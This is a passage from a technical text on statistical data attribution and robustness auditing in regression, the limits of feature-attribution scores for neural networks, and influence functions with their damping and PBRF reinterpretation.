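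An equivalent method is easier when a source has many rows. The matrix X′X and the list X′y are sums over rows, so each source contributes its own part to both. Subtracting a source's part from both and solving again gives the coefficients without that source. An analyst who stores these parts for each source can therefore compute the effect of deleting any source or combination of sources without going back to the rows.

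A group's effect can differ from the sum of its rows' effects by much more than it did for the house sale that a clerk entered twice. If the five-row example contains its last row twice, the slope is 0.25. Deleting one copy raises the slope to 0.28, an effect of 0.03, and deleting both raises it to 1.00, an effect of 0.75. The two single-row effects add up to 0.06, less than a tenth of the effect of deleting the pair.

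Statisticians call this masking, because each copy hides the influence of the other. It defeats Cook's distance as well, which falls from 17.25 for the single row to 0.07 for each copy. By that measure the most influential row is now the one at x = 1. Hu and colleagues give the general rule for c identical rows with a leverage of h each:

effect of deleting all c copies / effect of deleting one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

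Each copy in the example has a leverage of 0.479, so the ratio is 25, which matches the numbers above. The ratio grows without bound as ch approaches 1.

Conversely, deleting two rows can have less effect than deleting one of them, even when each deletion on its own has an effect in the same direction. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. The original five rows show a milder form of overlap. Deleting the row at x = 3 raises the slope by 0.01, but once the row at x = 10 is gone, the remaining rows lie on one line, so deleting the row at x = 3 as well changes nothing.

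Masking matters when paying or blaming suppliers for their data. If two suppliers each provided one copy of the last row, dropping either copy barely changes the model, so a supplier could conclude that its data had no influence. Averaging each supplier's effect over the possible orders of removal, as in the division of R-squared among features, gives each supplier half the joint effect, or 0.375. This is a reasonable way to split a payment, but it doesn't predict how the model would change if one supplier withdrew its copy.

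Better scores for single rows don't solve the problem. Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled scores also add up over rows, so they would predict 0.06 for the pair. Their theory justifies adding scores only when different rows are nearly unrelated, a condition that duplicates violate. For a least-squares regression on randomly scattered data with d features, they calculate that the sum stays close to the true group effect when the number of deleted rows is well below n/√d. Rows from a real source are less likely to be nearly unrelated, since those from one hospital or website tend to resemble each other.

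### Searching for the most damaging rows

Finding the small set of rows whose deletion would change a result the most is harder than measuring the effect of deleting a set known in advance. If deleting a handful of rows can reverse the sign of a coefficient, readers may doubt that the result would hold for a slightly different population.

Row effects interact, so sorting the rows by individual effect and taking those at the top isn't guaranteed to find the set with the largest combined effect. The only fully general method is to check every set, and there are too many. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) note in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that a dataset of 400 rows has over a billion sets of four. At one second per regression, checking them would take more than 33 years. The group deletion formula makes each check faster but doesn't reduce the number of checks.

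An exact method can avoid checking every set of rows, but it still slows down quickly as the number of features grows. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) studies a version of the problem in which one may also remove fractions of a row. It gives an exact algorithm whose running time, for a fixed number of features d, grows as a power of n, and that power increases with d. It also proves that the power must grow at least in proportion to d for any exact algorithm, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. An exact search is therefore impractical for a regression with dozens of features and thousands of rows, unless the data have some helpful structure.

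Analysts use two main shortcuts. The faster one adds up single-row scores. The slower, greedy one deletes the row with the largest effect in the desired direction, refits the regression, and repeats. In the duplicated example, a greedy search for a higher slope first deletes one copy, which raises the slope by 0.03. After the refit, deleting the other copy would raise it by 0.72.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compares these shortcuts on data where deleting at most 1% of the rows can reverse the slope's sign. In one simulation, the fitted slope is −0.99 for 1,000 points, but adding ten outliers far to the right raises it to 0.52. The method that adds up single-row scores selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and deleting them did not change the sign. The greedy search found all ten outliers.

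The study's real-data examples include 340 house sales from Ames, Iowa, a subset the researchers took from a larger dataset. A regression of price on pool area gives a coefficient of about $208 per square foot of pool. Without three of the houses, the coefficient is about −$7. Additive scores missed these three houses, even when they used exact single-row effects, but the greedy search found them. The greedy search also passed every other test in the study. On simulated data with 75,000 rows and 50 features, it took 76 seconds, while additive scores took less than a tenth of a second.

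Greedy search can also fail, because it never puts a row back. Moitra and Rohatgi regressed house values in 506 districts around Boston on the share of land zoned for large lots and on the crime rate. Greedy search had to delete 90% of the districts to bring the zoning coefficient to zero, although deleting 27% was enough. That smaller set contained every district with any large-lot zoning. In the districts that remain, the zoning share is always zero, so any zoning coefficient, including zero, fits equally well. This is a weaker reversal than one where the remaining data support the opposite conclusion. Huang and colleagues, who looked only at very small sets, found no realistic case in which greedy search with exact single-row effects failed.

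Similar problems arise when people use additive scores to decide which data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that small image classifiers trained on the examples with the best first-order scores did worse than classifiers trained on randomly selected examples. The sets chosen by score left out entire classes of images. The paper proposes adding a term for interactions between examples.

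### The microcredit case

Broderick and colleagues popularized the additive shortcut in economics. Their method computes the first-order effect of each row on the quantity of interest, sorts the rows, and adds up the largest effects until their sum is large enough that the conclusion should change. It then reruns the regression without those rows to check. If the sign changes, the result is certainly fragile, however rough the approximation used to choose the rows.

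Their best-known example is a randomized trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The regression's one feature records whether a household was in the group offered access to credit. Its coefficient is the estimated effect of the offer on business profit, in purchasing-power-adjusted dollars per two weeks.

| Households deleted | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
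| None | −4.55 | 5.88 |
| 1 | +0.40 | 3.19 |
| 15 | +7.03 | 2.55 |

The first-order score of the single household was 4.95, and deleting it changed the estimate by 4.95. The approximation works well here because no household has much leverage. With one yes-or-no feature, a row's leverage h is 1 divided by the size of its group, so 1 − h is nearly 1. The household is influential because its residual is large. If the two groups were roughly equal in size, its profit must have been about $40,000 away from its group's average. Deleting it also reduced the squared standard error by 71%, so this one household accounted for most of the uncertainty in the estimate.

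The search is also easy in this case. The coefficient is the difference between two group averages, so the rows whose removal changes it most are always those with the highest outcomes in one group and the lowest in the other. To find the 15 rows that change it most, we only need to try the 16 ways of dividing 15 removals between the groups. The search becomes computationally hard only when the regression has other features.

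The change of sign after one deletion is not very surprising, because the original estimate was less than one standard error from zero. Deleting 15 households has a more striking effect, making the estimate positive and 2.8 standard errors from zero. But the analysts chose those households for their effect on the estimate, and the usual standard error doesn't account for that choice, so the positive estimate is not evidence that microcredit raises profits. The result does show that the average depends heavily on fewer than 0.1% of the households.

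Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Broderick and colleagues show that, to first order, deleting the worst share α of the rows can shift an estimate by at most

standard error × √n × √(α(1 − α))

The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the product doesn't shrink as n grows. With 10,000 rows and α = 1%, the limit is about ten standard errors. An estimate five standard errors from zero would easily be statistically significant, but removing 100 well-chosen rows might still reverse it. This can happen even if the model is correct and the data contain no gross outliers, because it depends on the size of the effect compared with the noise in individual rows.

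Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, rather than throwing them out. That seems right for a worst-case test, because real changes in a population rarely remove exactly the rows that support a conclusion. Several of the results they checked were robust to deleting 5% or even 10% of the data.

### Certifying that no small set exists

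Finding a damaging set proves that a result is fragile, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Showing that a result is robust requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no set below a certain size can reverse it.

Moitra and Rohatgi computed such bounds for regressions with two or three features. In one regression on the Boston data, their search found a set of about 8% of the districts whose removal eliminates the effect of zoning, and their lower bound showed that eliminating it requires removing at least 22 of the 506 districts, or about 4%. They also regressed house values on each of the 156 ordered pairs of features. For 116 of these, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two. Removing fewer than ten districts was enough to change some results, while changing others required removing more than half. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*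 (2023) extended the approach to datasets from recent economics and political science, but useful lower bounds still could not be obtained for regressions with four or more features.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, overcame this limit by splitting the exact effect of deleting a set of rows into the sum of their first-order scores and a correction for interactions between rows. Sorting the rows by score gives the largest possible sum. Finding the exact maximum of the correction would be as hard as the original problem, so they calculate an upper bound that holds for every set of a given size. If the largest sum plus this bound is too small to bring the coefficient to zero, no set of that size can reverse its sign. This conclusion requires no assumptions about the data, although for some datasets the bound may be too high to be useful.

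When a regression includes coefficients for categories such as countries, deleting every row from one country makes that country's coefficient impossible to estimate, and the correction has no finite upper bound. A second version of the algorithm therefore adjusts the data for the categories first and then bounds the effect on the coefficient of interest.

The researchers applied it to 14 regressions from three published studies. These are four of the results:

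| Study | Rows | Smallest known set that reverses the sign | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy and the accuracy of reported economic growth | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, one regression | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, another regression | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Health insurance in Oregon, one health measure | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |

In the study of economic growth, deleting 2.8% of the rows reverses the main conclusion, and deleting 0.7% or less cannot reverse it. That regression has 209 features, most of them indicators for categories, and the certificate took 25 seconds to compute. For one of the cash-transfer regressions, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so five of the 4,543 rows is the smallest number whose deletion reverses the sign. In the Oregon regression, the smallest number is between 40 and 149, which is less than 1% of the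 data.

The same algorithms also work for a single prediction instead of a coefficient, because Rubinstein and Hopkins designed them to track any weighted sum of the coefficients, such as a prediction. A lender could use them to find limits on how many past borrowers would have to be removed from the training data for an applicant's score to cross the cutoff.

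## Feature scores for neural networks: what is proved and what tests find

A neural network has no fixed coefficients for its features, so researchers score features in other ways. Four popular scores are the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. In a linear model, all four follow from the coefficients, but in a neural network they can disagree even about whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

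### Four scores and what they give for a linear model

The simplest score is the gradient. Training uses the slopes of the loss for each parameter, but a feature score uses the slope of the model's output f for each feature at the case x:

gradientⱼ = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the case, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

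IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). For images, the baseline x′ is often completely black. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies the averaging over orders of entry to a single prediction. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S have the case's values and the method fills in the others. With p features,

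SHAPⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

These scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. With p features there are 2ᵖ sets of features, so a version called Kernel SHAP estimates the scores with a weighted regression on a sample of the sets.

LIME fits a small linear model g to the network's behavior around the case. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, it creates random variants z of the case, runs the network on each, and minimizes

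Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the variant z and the case x grows, and σ sets how fast. The coefficients of g are the scores, and the penalty keeps few enough of them nonzero for a person to read. LIME usually creates variants by switching off words or image patches, but some versions add random noise to the features instead.

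If the model is linear, the gradient for feature j is bⱼ everywhere, and Integrated Gradients gives the contribution bⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). SHAP gives the same contribution if it fills in missing features from the same baseline. Without its penalty, LIME gives bⱼ if it adds noise to the features, and bⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) if it switches them between the case's values and the baseline's. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, confirmed this pattern on a linear regression that predicts countries' life expectancy, with zero as the baseline. For the owner's house, with the average house as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would give the same $55,000 and $10,000 as before.

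When features are correlated, SHAP's scores also depend on how it fills in the missing features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, which use the known features to predict the unknown ones, and then assumed independence to make the computation practical. In the earlier regression, two features correlate 0.9 and have coefficients of 0.79 and −0.21. For a case one standard deviation above the mean on both, filling in missing features independently gives scores of 0.79 and −0.21. Conditional averages give 0.34 and 0.24 (assuming each feature predicts the other linearly), so the feature with the negative coefficient gets a positive score. The usual software fills in features independently.

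### What curvature changes

Some feature scores differ even for a curved function with one feature. An example is f(x) = 4x − x², which rises until x = 2 and then falls. With 0 as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both equal f(x) − f(0), because there is only one feature.

| x | Output | Slope | Integrated Gradients and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +2 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | +3 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

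At x = 3 the score is +3, although raising x to 3.1 lowers the output from 3 to 2.79. The slope falls from 4 to −2 along the path from 0 to 3, and its average of 1 times the change in x of 3 gives the score. At x = 4 the score is 0, although the output is more sensitive to x there than at the other two points. LIME's result depends on which variant is used. At x = 3, the variant that adds a little noise to x gives −2, and the one that switches x between 3 and 0 gives +3.

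The gradient has the opposite weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A user who relied on the gradient would wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect on the output.

Changing the baseline can also change the sign of a score. For 4x − x² at x = 3, the score is +3 with a baseline of 0, zero with a baseline of 1, and −1 with a baseline of 2. In a linear regression, we can remove the effect of the baseline by dividing the score by the distance from the baseline, which always gives the coefficient. Here the same division gives 1, 0 and −1, and none of these equals the slope at x = 3, which is −2.

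*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends that medical models use a baseline showing the same patient without the disease. If that baseline were perfect, only the features altered by the disease would differ from it, and Integrated Gradients would give all others a score of zero. In the paper's experiments, the scores were most accurate with this ideal baseline, less accurate with computer-generated approximations of it, and least accurate with a baseline of all zeros. The paper measures accuracy against the scores from the ideal baseline, so the result partly follows from the definition. Such a baseline still makes sense if a doctor wants to know what distinguishes this patient from a healthy one.

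### The impossibility theorem

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are appealing partly because their inventors derived them from axioms. Lundberg and Lee proved that only SHAP's formula satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar case for Integrated Gradients. Other researchers found counterexamples to their claims of uniqueness, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied four sets of axioms that do single it out. Such proofs establish that a score is the only one with certain properties, but not that those properties help with a particular question.

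Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied one common question: how does the output respond when a feature changes near the case? Their theorem covers every method that satisfies two axioms:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline data.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the one that its own function would get alone.

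Integrated Gradients satisfies both, and so does SHAP with independent filling-in. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes models that behave in any chosen way inside the neighborhood and follow straight segments outside it. Large enough networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero meet the second assumption, because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

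Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise the model's estimate. The null hypothesis is that the estimate rises with income near the applicant's case, and the alternative is that it falls. A test is any rule that turns the feature scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects it. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For every rule, the theorem gives

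specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An applicant who ignores the scores and flips a coin reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each. So nobody can guarantee that using the scores will work better than random guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case but have the same score. For instance, f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − x² both score +3 at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, but the first is increasing there and the second is decreasing. In general, we can choose any behavior near the case and then adjust the function between that region and the baseline until f(x) − f(x′) has the value we want. By completeness, that difference is the score of a one-feature model, and linearity extends the construction to one feature among many. Any rule that uses only the scores must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability h for both models, so its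 specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h.

Linear models avoid this problem because a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so changing it far from the case also changes its slope at the case. If a feature is 3 above its baseline and its score is 3, the slope must be 1. Logistic regression partly avoids the problem too. Its probability follows a curve, but it always rises or always falls as a feature increases, so scores measured from a single baseline still show the direction of the effect.

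The theorem is about worst cases, and a user who knows more about the network may do better. For example, a user who knows that the developer has forced the estimate never to fall as income rises already knows the direction. But the problem doesn't require contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyze simple curves such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with baseline data that have a mean of 0 and a variance between 0.5 and 1, the score has a different sign from the slope for about 30% of these curves. They also prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. The impossibility result for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still applies to this task.

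### Trained networks and direct queries

To see whether ordinary training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases. For each case they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. This gave them the correct answers about whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

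SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the case) sometimes did much better. On the image data, no method clearly beat guessing.

The results on direction seem partly due to the experiment treating a high score as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. When the baseline is the mean, this fails even for a linear model, because a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative score whenever its value is below the mean. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, so that no value was below the baseline. Dividing each score by the feature's value minus its baseline would have been a fairer test on tabular data. How the experiment read the scores would not explain the failures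 on the question about sensitivity or the gradient's poor results on images.

Their remedy is to define the question precisely and put it to the model directly. To find out whether raising x from 3 lowers 4x − x², one only has to compute the output at 3.1. To find out whether the output depends on a feature at all, one can try n random values within a distance δ and see whether the output changes. This never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, the probability of detecting a change of size ε is

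1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the dependence with 92% probability. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. That is a lot for one prediction, but many practical questions concern a particular change to a single feature, and a few queries can answer those.

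### The case for scores with a baseline

The main defense of SHAP and Integrated Gradients is that they divide up the difference between this output and the output at the baseline, rather than measure the effect of a small change. For 4x − x², the score of +3 at x = 3 is correct in that sense because the output is 3 higher than at the baseline, and the score of 0 at x = 4 is correct because the output is the same as at the baseline. For the function that goes flat, a baseline score attributes the whole rise from 0 to 1 to the feature, while the gradient doesn't reflect it. An insurer who wants to divide a premium among a customer's characteristics needs scores like these, because slopes don't add up to the difference in output.

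Han and colleagues generalize this defense. They show that eight popular methods, including these four, fit a linear function to the model over different neighborhoods and with different measures of error. The gradient fits the model over an infinitely small neighborhood, Integrated Gradients over the line to the baseline, and SHAP over the combinations of present and absent features. They also prove, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that however well a linear explanation fits over one neighborhood, its error over some other neighborhood is at least the smallest worst-case error any linear function could achieve over all inputs. So no linear explanation of a curved model is best for every question.

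They illustrated this with a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features. In one test they set the features with the lowest scores to zero, which should barely change the output if those features are unimportant. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients did best on this test. In another test they added random noise to the low-scoring features, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best, so which methods came out ahead depended on the choice of test.

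This defense is limited because, with several features, the baseline fixes only the total of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the feature with the value 1, while averaging over orders gives each feature half. They call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

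Users also draw conclusions that the defense doesn't support. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The curve at x = 4 shows why this doesn't follow. To find out what would happen without the rule, it is better to run the analysis without it.

### Tests with a known answer

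Disagreement between scores doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, so researchers construct tests where they know something about the correct answer. An early and influential example is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). A saliency map is an image whose brightness shows each pixel's score. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A score that reflects what the network has learned should change in both tests.

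The gradient map changed substantially when the weights were randomized, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map as before. The maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized. With the signs of the scores included, however, their correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once. The outline probably survives because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so a map that ignores signs can look convincing even for a network that has learned nothing.

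Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so the correct maps for trained and random networks would look alike. They designed tasks where the correct maps must differ. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, and only the photograph from a particular group of classes determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Failing the original test is therefore not enough to rule a method out, and passing it is weak evidence for a method because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

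In a stricter design, researchers add a feature whose role they control. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 cat pictures from 4,800 dog pictures. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In a second version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in a third, none did. They measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture.

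| Training data | Tested with watermark linked to dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark linked to dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with the watermark mostly on dogs did much worse when it no longer indicated the animal, so they had clearly relied on it. A useful score should distinguish them from the other networks. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, and compared the average score inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been linked to the animal in training explained at most 3%. The score maps resembled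 the output of a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network.

Some of the high scores may still be accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark must have affected their outputs. A network may also use an uninformative watermark to correct for the way it alters the pixels underneath. But a developer still can't tell from a bright watermark on a map whether the network uses it as a shortcut. Testing the network on pictures without the link reveals the shortcut much more clearly, with a drop from 0.92 to 0.79.

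The choice of baseline probably contributed. When the researchers reversed the encoding so that bright pixels had small values, the watermark received much lower scores, as one would expect from methods that multiply a slope by the distance from zero.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measured the correct answer on the network itself. For their table, they trained a network on about four million cases with three features and defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when it drops by one of 100 steps. Their pictures were silhouettes of artificial birds, and the true importance of a part, such as a wing, was the change in output when they removed it. The training data included birds with missing parts, so removal didn't produce an unfamiliar kind of picture. The similarity between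 true and estimated importance is 1 for a perfect match:

| Score | Table, one-step change | Pictures, removal of a part |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 0.380 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 | 0.342 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.293 |

The gradient's near-perfect result on the table is unsurprising, because the effect of a one-step change is almost the definition of a slope. The methods with a baseline of zero were estimating a different quantity. The test that removes a part of a bird should suit them better, but Integrated Gradients did no better than the gradient on it. This is some evidence against relying on the baseline defense for images, but it isn't strong. The benchmark gives every pixel of a part the same true importance, which penalizes methods that score pixels one by one, and Kernel SHAP used only 25 samples per explanation.

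Other benchmarks define a feature's true importance differently. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 features each, of which only five or six matter, and defines a feature's true importance as its slope times its distance from the mean. A method could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other just because the definitions differ. *AGOP-IxG* computes the slopes from the function that generated the data, not from the trained network, and tests the methods only on cases that the network classifies correctly.

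*XAI-Units* (2025) points out, however, that different models can fit the same data equally well using different rules, so knowing how researchers generated the data doesn't establish what a trained network relies on. It therefore builds small networks by hand, with weights that make the correct scores known. A wrong score on such a network is clearly an error in the scoring method, but a correct score is only weak evidence that the method works on networks with millions of learned weights.

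## Why the regression formula breaks down for a network's training data

Least squares has an exact formula for the effect of deleting a training row, but neural networks don't. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that computing one example's exact effect on a network can be NP-complete in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm solves the problem quickly in general. Researchers therefore use the influence function, the first-order estimate that understated the effect of some deletions even in a regression. Frank Hampel introduced it in 1974 to study how single observations affect an estimate. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* applied it to neural networks.

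### Deriving the influence function

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimize it. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ). All slopes must be zero at the new minimum:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the slopes of J change by HΔ, where H is the Hessian of J at θ*. They were zero before the move, so HΔ must cancel the slopes that the extra weight adds. This gives

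Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n. An output f then changes by Δ times its own gradient, so the estimated deletion effect is

(1/n) × ∇f(θ*)′ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Once an example is removed, training no longer minimizes its loss, and ∇L points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The inverse Hessian adjusts the direction and size of the resulting parameter change for the curvature of the training loss. The gradient of f converts the parameter change into a change in the output.

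The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of parameters, that training has reached it, and that H has an inverse. The loss must also be smooth. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), for example, requires continuous second derivatives and bounded third derivatives.

Least squares meets all these conditions as long as no feature column is a linear combination of the others. If the loss is half the squared residual, then H = X′X/n and ∇L = −xᵢeᵢ, so the first-order estimate of the change in the coefficients is again −(X′X)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ. Even then, the estimate is not exact, as the five-row example showed. For a network, the estimate has this first-order error as well as errors from the conditions that fail.

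### A network with two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to break the formula. It multiplies its input by a and the result by b. Suppose its only training example has an input of 1 and an outcome of 1, so that the output is ab and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. The Hessian is

H = [[b², 2ab − 1], [2ab − 1, a²]]

At a = b = 1 the fit is perfect and H = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has no inverse. The weights (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) also fit perfectly, and the loss is zero along the whole curve connecting these solutions.

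If we now add an example with an input of 1 and an outcome of 2, again with a small weight ε, the gradient of its loss is (−1, −1). If a and b change at rates u and v as ε grows, the formula requires only that u + v = 1. The rates could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2, so the separate effects on a and b are undefined. The output ab still rises at a rate of 1 in every case. This rate is correct, because the best output is now (1 + 2ε)/(1 + ε), whose derivative at ε = 0 is 1.

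For other examples, no first-order effect exists. Suppose the network has a second output equal to a alone, and the new example's outcome for that output is 2. Its gradient is (−1, 0), so u + v would have to equal both 1 and 0. The best parameters are now a = 2 and b = 0.5, however small the example's weight. An infinitesimal change in the data therefore moves the best solution a finite distance, which no estimate based on a rate of change can describe.

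Stopping training early causes a different error. At a = b = 0.5, the output is 0.25 and H has an inverse, but the loss curves downward toward the minimum at (1, 1). The formula estimates that adding the earlier example, with an outcome of 2 for ab, would lower the output at a rate of 3.5, although an example with a higher outcome should raise it.

Both problems are normal in large networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) that such networks usually have many equally good solutions. Developers also tend to stop training before it reaches any of them, to save money and avoid overfitting.

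### Damping

Researchers usually add a small number λ, the damping term, to each diagonal entry of the Hessian and use (H + λI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹. Many also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For common losses, G has no negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse. In the network that stopped at a = b = 0.5, the formula with G and very light damping predicts that the output rises at a rate of about 1.75, which at least has the right sign.

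Damping does little harm when an example's gradient avoids the flat directions. At a = b = 1, with λ = 0.01, the example with an outcome of 2 for ab raises the output at a rate of 0.995 instead of 1. For the example with an outcome of 2 for a alone, however, the estimate depends almost entirely on λ:

| Damping term λ | Estimated rate of change in a |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 500 |

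Damping also changes what the score measures. Adding λ to the diagonal has the same effect as adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the training objective, which penalizes moving the parameters away from their current values. The score then estimates how the existing model would adjust under that penalty. A model trained from scratch without the example has no such penalty and could end up at a distant solution.

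### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated five reasons why an influence estimate can differ from the result of retraining:

| Source of the difference | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training from the original starting weights can reach a different solution than continuing from the trained ones. |
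| Proximity gap | Damping penalizes moving away from the current parameters. |
| Non-convergence gap | If training was unfinished, further training also improves the fit to the remaining examples. |
| Linearization error | The estimate extrapolates from a rate of change. |
| Solver error | The software only approximates the product with the inverse matrix. |

They measured these differences in models ranging from logistic regressions to small language models, deleting 20 random examples from each, one at a time. In the logistic regressions, all five differences were small. In the neural networks, the three gaps were usually at least ten times larger than the two errors. So for the networks, the calculation fairly accurately estimated a different quantity from the effect of retraining.

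Bae and colleagues call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ D(new output for i, current output for i) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ stands for the current parameters, whether or not training has finished, and ε = 1/n for a deletion. D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new outputs have moved from the current ones. For squared error, using D amounts to replacing every training outcome with the model's current prediction. The current parameters are then optimal by construction when ε is zero. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out, this choice of objective also provides the invertible matrix that the derivation needs.

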